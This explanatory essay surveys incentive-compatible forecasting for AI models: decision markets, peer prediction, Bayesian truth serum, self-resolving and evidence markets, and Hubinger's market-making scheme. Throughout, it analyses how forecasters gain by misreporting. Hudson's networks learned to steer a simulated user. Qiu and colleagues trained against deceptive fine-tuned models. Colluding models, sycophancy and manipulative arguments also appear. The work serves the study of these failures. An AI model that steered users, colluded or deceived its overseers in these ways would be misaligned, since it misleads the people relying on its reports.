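Some forecasts affect the world mainly through one person's decision. In a decision market, traders forecast the result of each option, the operator takes the most promising one, and bets on the others are void. This gives traders an incentive to steer the choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024) gives an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). Suppose a lone forecaster knows that one treatment succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and receives a logarithmic score for the chosen treatment. If it reports honestly, the operator chooses the first treatment and the expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives the first a 20% chance, the operator chooses the second, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

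Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule prevents this if the operator always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the operator doesn't have to put a value on each one. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) notes that Othman and Sandholm found a similar problem in some decision markets, where a fully informed trader with no outside interest can gain by causing a worse choice.

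For example, suppose the LMSR price for the first treatment is correct at 0.5, while the price for the second is 0.1 and should be 0.25. With b = 100, a trader that corrects only the second price earns nothing, because the operator will choose the first treatment and cancel bets on the second. If the trader also pushes the first price down to 0.2, the operator chooses the second treatment. The trader then expects to gain $9.2 on the second treatment, and the operator cancels its misleading bet on the first. Another trader could expect to gain $22.3 by restoring the first price to 0.5, but only if there is time before the decision.

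In 2011, Yiling Chen and three coauthors showed that the operator can restore the incentive to forecast honestly by choosing at random, giving each option some chance of being chosen. The operator divides each payment by the chosen option's probability, so an option with a 1% chance pays 100 times as much when chosen. A forecast's expected payment then doesn't depend on how likely its option is to be chosen. But the operator must sometimes take an option it believes is bad, and Hudson points out that people often can't commit to that.

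Hudson instead has at least two forecasters compete. Each receives its own proper score minus the average of the others' scores, so the payments add up to zero. With equal stakes, this is the weighted-score wagering rule described earlier, up to a constant factor. The operator takes the option whose most favorable forecast is best. Hudson proves that if every forecaster knows the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the operator takes the best option and all the forecasts for it are honest.

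In the treatment example, steering the operator to the more predictable treatment would raise everyone's score equally, so nobody would gain an advantage. If one of two forecasters gives the first treatment a 20% chance, the other can honestly report 50%. The operator then chooses the first treatment, and the honest forecaster expects to gain 0.22 at the other's expense. If one forecaster instead exaggerates a bad option's chances, its rival can report honestly and profit when the operator chooses that option.

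Hudson also proves that any symmetric combination of scoring and decision rules with this guarantee must use zero-sum payments, so honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. The guarantee covers only the chosen option. Forecasters have no reason to lie about the other options, but no strong reason to be accurate about them either. An operator can get honest forecasts for a few acceptable options by choosing randomly among them, without ever risking a terrible option.

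In a toy experiment, Hudson trained small neural networks to forecast eight outcomes under each of eight actions. A simulated user was more likely to take actions with better forecasts, and training took into account how the forecasts affected that choice. Networks trained on their own scores became very accurate about the chosen action because they steered the user toward predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it, and when the two competing forecasts differed slightly, it reduced steering faster than removing the incentive to steer did.

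The theorem's main weakness is that it assumes all forecasters know the true probabilities, in which case there would be nothing to aggregate. With imperfect models, trusting the most favorable forecast also favors options that one of the models has overestimated. Hudson's networks had slightly different information in some tests, but no experiment gave them separate evidence or let them collude. If one owner controls all the forecasters, the payments always total zero, so the owner has no reason to be honest.

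Zero-sum payments can also help when the forecast affects the public directly. In the example with a fixed point at 0.6, if the operator published the average of two forecasts, both forecasters would report 0.65 when paid by their own Brier scores and 0.6 under zero-sum payments. But 0 and 1 would both still be equilibria in the example of the bank with three depositors, so somebody would have to choose between them.

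### Choosing among accurate forecasts

The operator can ask for a separate forecast for each action it might take. In Boeken and colleagues' Covid-19 example, the correct forecasts are few cases with social distancing and many without it, and both remain correct after they are published. Separate forecasts work when publishing them affects the outcome only by influencing which action is taken. If a central bank guarantees deposits, depositors have no reason to react to a forecast, so only one forecast conditional on a guarantee is correct. Without a guarantee, depositors still react and all three fixed points remain.

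Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary proper scores still do not, in general, reward correct conditional forecasts. One of their remedies is to reward a forecast only for being close to the true probability, with no bonus for certainty. If two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ follow the same public forecast p, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) has an expected value of (p − f(p))², where f(p) is the true probability once p is published. A forecaster penalized by this product does equally well in expectation at every fixed point, where p = f(p), and worse anywhere else, so it has no reason to misreport or to prefer one fixed point to another. However, the method needs two outcomes, and many important events happen only once.

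Another approach is to hide the forecast from anyone who could react to it. Maxwell suggests asking what would happen if everyone ignored the forecast. That question has one answer, but to pay for accuracy the operator must sometimes keep the forecast secret and not act on it. Sealed wagers suit this better than a market with a public price. If the operator publishes or acts on the forecast, it may no longer be accurate, as happened with the Ebola projection, but it can still be useful as a warning.

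A person could also choose from a list of fixed points, which are forecasts that would be accurate once announced. The operator would ask the models how likely the bank is to fail if the announced forecast were 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, identify the fixed points, and announce the one at 0%. But the operator can make only one announcement, so the models' answers about the others can't be scored, and the incentive problems of decision markets return. Choosing the announcement at random would be a poor remedy because the operator would sometimes have to announce that the bank will fail.

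Herbert Simon's 1954 analysis of election forecasts suggests a way to choose among predictions that would come true if published. He showed that if voters respond continuously to a published prediction, at least one prediction will come true without changing the winner. Others may come true only by reversing the result. An operator that wants to avoid deciding elections could use a hidden forecast to estimate who would win if it published nothing, then publish a prediction that would come true with the same winner.

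## Questions that no outcome will settle

Every bet needs an observable outcome, and many questions put to models have none. Nobody can rerun history to learn whether a policy caused a fall in crime. Other questions have answers that take too much work to check, such as whether a code change contains a security flaw that no attacker has found yet. An operator can still pay for answers to such questions, but must base the payment on something other than the truth, such as another model's report or a later forecast.

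### Peer prediction

Suppose two models review a code change, and experience shows that 20% of changes are flawed. Each model independently detects 60% of real flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound changes. If one model detects a flaw, rightly or wrongly, the chance that the other does too is 40%, compared with 15% if the first detects none.

The obvious scheme, rewarding both models when their reports match, fails here because a model that has detected a flaw still assigns a 60% probability to its partner reporting none. Its expected reward is therefore higher if it also reports none.

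Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays a report for how well it predicts another participant's report. With two models, it works as follows:

1. Each model privately reports "flaw" or "no flaw".
2. The operator, who must know the figures above, converts the first model's report into a forecast that the second will report a flaw. "Flaw" becomes 40% and "no flaw" becomes 15%.
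3. The operator scores this forecast against the second model's actual report with a proper scoring rule, and pays the first model accordingly.
4. The operator then swaps the roles and pays the second model.

If its partner reports honestly, a model that detects a flaw has an expected penalty under the Brier score of 0.24 for reporting it and 0.30 for hiding it. A model that detects no flaw has an expected penalty of 0.13 for saying so and 0.19 for reporting one anyway. Honest reporting therefore has the lower expected penalty in both cases.

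### Empty answers

Honest reporting is one equilibrium, but there is another in which both models always report "no flaw" without reading the code. Each then has a penalty of 0.02, compared with an average of 0.15 when both are honest. Neither can gain by switching alone, because reporting "flaw" would raise its penalty to 0.16.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) explain in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* that the usual remedy relies on many similar questions. For example, an operator can reward two models by the rate at which their reports match on the same change, minus the rate at which they match on different changes. Honest models match 76% of the time on the same change and 68% on different ones, so they earn 0.08. Models that always report "no flaw" match 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing.

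A remedy for single questions brings in a third model. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have this "expert" forecast the second model's answer twice, before and after reading the first model's answer. The first model earns the increase in the expert's logarithmic score. In the code example, honest reports earn 0.028 on average. If both models always answer "no flaw" and the expert knows this, both of its forecasts are 100% and the models earn zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that, if everyone shares the same prior, no other equilibrium pays more than the honest one. (Some pay the same, for example if both models swap the words "flaw" and "no flaw".)

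The proof assumes that the expert adapts. If the expert still expected honest reviews, it would raise its forecast of "no flaw" from 80% to 85% each time, and the empty answers would earn 0.061, more than twice as much as honest ones. Qiu and colleagues reward experts with a logarithmic score to give them a reason to adapt, but a language model with fixed weights may not adapt.

They also cover models with different priors, provided many participants and experts come from the same population. Their bound requires about 1,300 participants and 1,300 experts to keep the possible gain from lying on a yes-or-no question below 0.1, with 95% confidence, if two models' probabilities can differ by a factor of 2.7 and one answer can change the probability of another by the same factor.

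In experiments, the method worked with far fewer models. Qiu and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious fine-tuning had made less truthful and trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Models asked to judge answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

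### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (BTS), from 2004, doesn't require the operator to know how common each answer is. Each model gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Let x_k be the share that gives answer k, and let g_k be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for k. A model that gives answer a and makes predictions y_k scores

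ln(x_a / g_a) + Σ_k x_k ln(y_k / x_k).

The first part, the information score, rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions and is never positive.

Suppose the first model in the code example reports a flaw and predicts that 40% of answers will be "flaw", while the second reports no flaw and predicts 15% for "flaw". Each answer has a share of one half. The geometric mean of the predictions is 0.245 for "flaw" and 0.714 for "no flaw", so "flaw" is surprisingly common. The first model scores 0.714 − 0.020 = 0.69, and the second scores −0.356 − 0.337 = −0.69.

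Two models are too few for the incentives to work, because each model's own answer makes up half of the observed share. A model that has seen no flaw expects a score of −0.10 if it says so and +0.66 if it claims to have seen one. In a very large group of honest models, no single answer affects the shares, and an honest answer has the higher expected information score.

| The model saw | Honest answer | Opposite answer |
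|---|---|---|
| A flaw | +0.28 | −0.29 |
| No flaw | +0.03 | −0.37 |

BTS also has trouble with empty answers. When the two parts of the score have equal weight, the scores always add up to zero, whatever the models report (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*). An honest group therefore gets no higher a total score than one in which every model says "no flaw" and predicts that all the others will too. Halving the weight on predictions fixes this in the example, since honest models then average 0.04 and the others still get zero.

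The same principle can select an answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks whichever answer is more common than the group predicted. If 30% of a large group reports a flaw, the average prediction for that answer is 22.5%, so the rule picks "flaw" even though 70% disagree. This helps when a minority has information and correctly predicts that most others lack it.

### Testing truth serum on language models

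In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (2026), Liu tested several versions of BTS on 871 code-review items that four language models had judged. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote, a statistically significant difference. A smaller test on 150 general-knowledge, misconception and science questions showed the same pattern. However, every version had an expected calibration error 21% to 32% lower than the vote's. Liu attributes both results to BTS pulling judgments toward the middle, which loses some correct answers but reduces overconfidence. BTS might therefore be useful for estimating confidence after a vote has chosen the answer.

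Liu tested BTS as a way of combining answers, so the results provide little evidence about whether payments would make models more honest. The test also used only four models, while the theory assumes a large group.

A more basic problem is that models learn from much of the same text. BTS can work when models share a prior, as copies of one model automatically do. But in the code example, the models' errors were also independent given whether the code was flawed. Models with the same training data lack that independence, so a surprisingly common answer may be a shared mistake. Liu adds that language models aren't strategic agents, and that their stated confidence is sampled text that may not reflect a coherent belief.

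Peer prediction can reward shared mistakes. Suppose two models ignore the code's logic and report a flaw whenever a certain word appears, which happens in 20% of changes. Their reports always match, so under the scoring rule of Qiu and colleagues each would score 0.50 on average once the expert had learned the pattern, 18 times the average for honest reviewers. The proof that honest reporting scores highest excludes this case by assuming that each report depends only on the model's own private answer.

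Mytsyk and colleagues accept that BTS measures a model's beliefs, and they use it to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to give an answer because the user seems to favor it. A measure of beliefs is enough for that purpose. They sampled a group of answers from one model to each true-or-false question, scored them with BTS, and used the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, so they didn't need to know the correct answers. After training, the model changed 4% of its answers under pressure from a user, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

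The truth-telling guarantee may not explain this success. A simpler rule that also gives higher rewards for rare answers, but doesn't ask for predictions, worked too. Two versions of BTS designed for small groups, which don't reward rarity, didn't work. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that rewarding rare answers more causes the improvement. According to their review, *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) applied the same idea and found that surprisingly likely answers were more truthful on TruthfulQA.

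### Markets that resolve themselves

The self-resolving market of Srinivasan and colleagues combines judgments as it collects them, unlike peer prediction and BTS, which only collect separate reports. Each trader forecasts once, after seeing the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing, and if it does, the last forecast is used in place of the outcome. In an LMSR version, each yes share pays the final forecast in dollars instead of $1 or nothing. If that forecast is 0.9, each yes share pays 90 cents, and with b = 100, a trader that had moved the price from 0.5 to 0.8 would gain about $33.

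A trader could profit by misleading the trader that resolves its bet. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the price is 0.5 and the first trader's evidence could justify either 0.49 or 0.99. The first trader has the evidence for 0.49 but reports 0.99. If the second trader knows almost nothing, believes this report and closes the market near 0.99, the first trader gains about $64, whereas reporting 0.49 would have earned it almost nothing.

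The remedy is to put enough informed traders between a bet and its resolution. Each one adds independent evidence, which weakens the effect of an early lie on the final forecast. The last k traders, whose bets would resolve too soon, receive a flat fee. Suppose each trader has a separate test that is right 80% of the time. By the paper's formula, k = 6 is enough to make honesty the strictly best strategy for traders paid by forecast, if the others are honest. To have about ten such traders, the operator would close the market with probability 1/16 after each forecast.

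This result needs several assumptions:

- Traders share a prior, update by Bayes' rule and care only about expected profit, and they all know this about one another.
- Their evidence is independent given the true answer.
- Different pieces of evidence lead to different forecasts, so later traders can work out what earlier ones saw.
- Every trader's evidence is at least somewhat informative, and none is close to conclusive.

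Language models fit these assumptions poorly. In Galanis's experiments, they often failed to infer evidence from prices. Copies of one model also can't easily supply six independent pieces of evidence, because their errors are strongly correlated. If the copies share a misconception, the last one will confirm it and the market will pay every copy that agreed.

Uninformative forecasts are still an equilibrium. If all traders report the same number, those after the first don't improve on the previous forecast, so they earn nothing, which is less than they would earn by trading honestly. The first trader can profit by moving the price from its starting point to the agreed number. If one owner controlled all the accounts and reported 0.99 every time, it would collect about $64 from the operator without providing any information.

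### Resolving on evidence

Evidence markets, which Hossain and colleagues proposed in June 2026, resolve based on evidence that traders submit. In their main example, traders forecast which AI model is better at some task, and the evidence consists of test questions with correct answers. A trader can submit a forecast, evidence or both.

The market is an LMSR in which b falls as good evidence accumulates. A trader receives the logarithmic score of its forecast at the new b and pays the score of the previous forecast at the old b. Suppose the price is 0.5 and a trader submits test questions that lower b from 100 to 90. Even if it leaves the forecast unchanged, it gains 10 × ln 2, or $6.93, whatever the result. At a price of 0.9, its expected gain would be only $3.25, because evidence is worth less when the price is already close to 0 or 1. The initial b still sets the operator's maximum loss.

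The market closes after K pieces of evidence and chooses a winner by a weighted lottery. Each alternative has a weight of exp(θ/τ), where θ is the fraction of the evidence that supports it and τ is set by the operator. The lottery limits what a trader can gain by withholding evidence, but it also makes the resolution less accurate. Suppose the market closes after 100 test questions, ten of which are held by one trader, and model A gets 70 of the 100 right while model B gets 50 right.

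| τ | Chance that the lottery picks A | Most that withholding ten questions could shift a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 50 points |
| 1 | 55% | 5 points |

With τ = 1, the price is a forecast of something close to a coin toss. Hossain and colleagues reply that the operator can ignore the lottery's result and read the evidence directly, since traders have a reason to submit all the evidence they have. The collection of test questions would then be more useful than the price.

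Traders could also submit false, irrelevant or duplicate evidence. Peer prediction is a poor way to check for this because the reviewers may have bets of their own. Hossain and colleagues instead use a language model as a judge. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can bid for the right to challenge it by staking money and submitting a counterargument. The judge then reconsiders, and the challenger loses its stake if the decision stands. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge remains a single point of failure.

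The bound on manipulation covers withholding evidence, but a language model can also write new evidence. A trader with a bet on A could submit only questions that A answers correctly and B doesn't. These questions could all be accurate, relevant and new, so the judge would have no grounds to reject them. The proposed quality score would even favor them, because it rewards questions that separate the models.

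### A person's final opinion as the outcome

In 2020, Evan Hubinger proposed a scheme called "AI safety via market making", in which the resolution is what a person believes after hearing the arguments. One model, the market maker, predicts the person's final answer. Another, the adversary, tries to shift the prediction. For a yes-or-no question, training works like this:

1. The market maker predicts how likely the person is to answer yes in the end, say 60%.
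2. The adversary writes the argument that it expects will change this prediction most. If the prediction drops to 30%, the adversary earns 0.3.
3. The two repeat this until the prediction settles or they run out of rounds.
4. The person reads all the arguments and answers. The operator scores each of the market maker's predictions against that answer.

The adversary is like a trader that can influence the event it bets on. After training, the operator discards the adversary and questions only the market maker. If the market maker's prediction is stable, no further argument would change it much, so it should match what the person would believe after hearing every argument.

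That belief could still be wrong, because, as Hubinger accepts, a false argument might persuade people more than any true one. One partial remedy is to let the adversary question the previous round's argument in each new round, since it would earn a reward for exposing a lie and shifting the prediction back. This fails if an argument persuades the person to stop reading. One commenter imagined a message telling the person to run out of the room, after which no further argument could change the result.

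Another critic argued that market making can handle fewer questions than debate. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, while in market making the person has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments they can read. Hubinger replied that arguments could rely on the market maker's answers to smaller questions. A person who can add only two numbers at a time could check the sum of a long list by adding the market maker's sums for its two halves, and could check each half in the same way. The critic answered that many questions don't break down into simpler ones, and that the arguments could then be circular. The argument for "8 − 5 = 2" might rely on "2 + 5 = 8", and the argument for "2 + 5 = 8" might rely on "8 − 5 = 2".

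Training might also never converge. Suppose the question is how many of a set of coins landed heads, and the person can see only the coins that the adversary reveals. The adversary would earn nothing if the market maker always predicted the right total. But it could keep the person's final answer unpredictable by revealing coins at random, or sometimes none, and so continue to earn rewards. Hubinger replied that an adversary that optimizes only for its current step wouldn't choose a strategy to influence how the market maker learns. The critic doubted that the proposed training would produce such an adversary.

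*From Competition to Coordination* (November 2025) studies a simplified version of the scheme. One model played both roles through prompting, without training. It judged each question up to ten times, stopping early if the last three judgments were within 0.2 of one another. The table shows the average change in accuracy from its first judgment to its last, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
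|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Results for individual models ranged from a gain of 20.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the justice questions to a loss of 3.5 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the commonsense questions. Medium-sized models tended to gain the most.

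These results don't show that a market helped. No model staked money, and no person gave a final opinion for the market maker to predict. The main baseline was the model's own first answer, so some of the gain may come from asking it to think again. The paper also reports accuracy up to 8% higher than in debate, which is a better comparison. The stopping rule is loose, since judgments of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 count as settled even though the answer has changed from yes to no.

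### Models as referees

Even when a question has an observable outcome, someone has to decide what happened, and a wrong decision affects every bet on the question. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three models the same search results and had them settle 1,189 questions from Kalshi. The OpenAI model is named as GPT-5 nano in the paper's methods but as GPT-4o in its results.

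| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI model alone | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 81.2% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after the models read one another's reasoning | 76.1% |

If the models' errors had been independent, a majority would have been right about 91% of the time, but the errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. In one case, all three models had only old forecasts of the S&P 500. They took the lack of later reports as evidence that the index had not passed a certain level, although it had.

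The paper's counts don't support Kota's explanation that persuasive errors caused the poor result after discussion. Models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers after reading the others' reasoning, and these changes reduced the total number of correct answers by two. Most of the seven-point drop must therefore have been present before the discussion began, perhaps because of some other difference between the two runs.

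On 47% of the questions, the models agreed and their average confidence was high, and these rulings were right 97.9% of the time. When the models disagreed, the majority was right only 58% of the time. Kota suggests settling the first group of questions automatically and sending the rest to people.

Errors in resolution change what an honest trader should bet. Suppose a referee is wrong on 17% of questions, whichever answer is true. A yes share in an event with a 90% chance pays out only 76% of the time, so a trader that knows this should stop at a price of 0.76. If it moved an LMSR price from 0.5 to 0.9, with b = 100, its expected profit would be $6.9, compared with $36.8 if the referee made no errors. With an error rate of 2.1%, the right price would be 0.88. An operator could correct prices for random errors if it knew the error rate. Mistakes that the referee shares with the traders are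 harder to correct for, because the market pays models for making them.

On some questions, people disagree about which ruling is correct. In 2025, traders on Polymarket bet more than $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. He appeared in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. Polymarket sends such disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token, who chose "no". Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked five models with web search to settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions. The models agreed with the final vote 71% to 90% of the time. The prompts told them to use only information from before the vote, but a model that found later reports could have copied the result.

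Agreement with the vote doesn't make a ruling correct. An operator would do better to avoid ambiguous questions, but they are hard to spot in advance. Wen and colleagues asked models to predict from a question's rules whether traders would dispute it. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.
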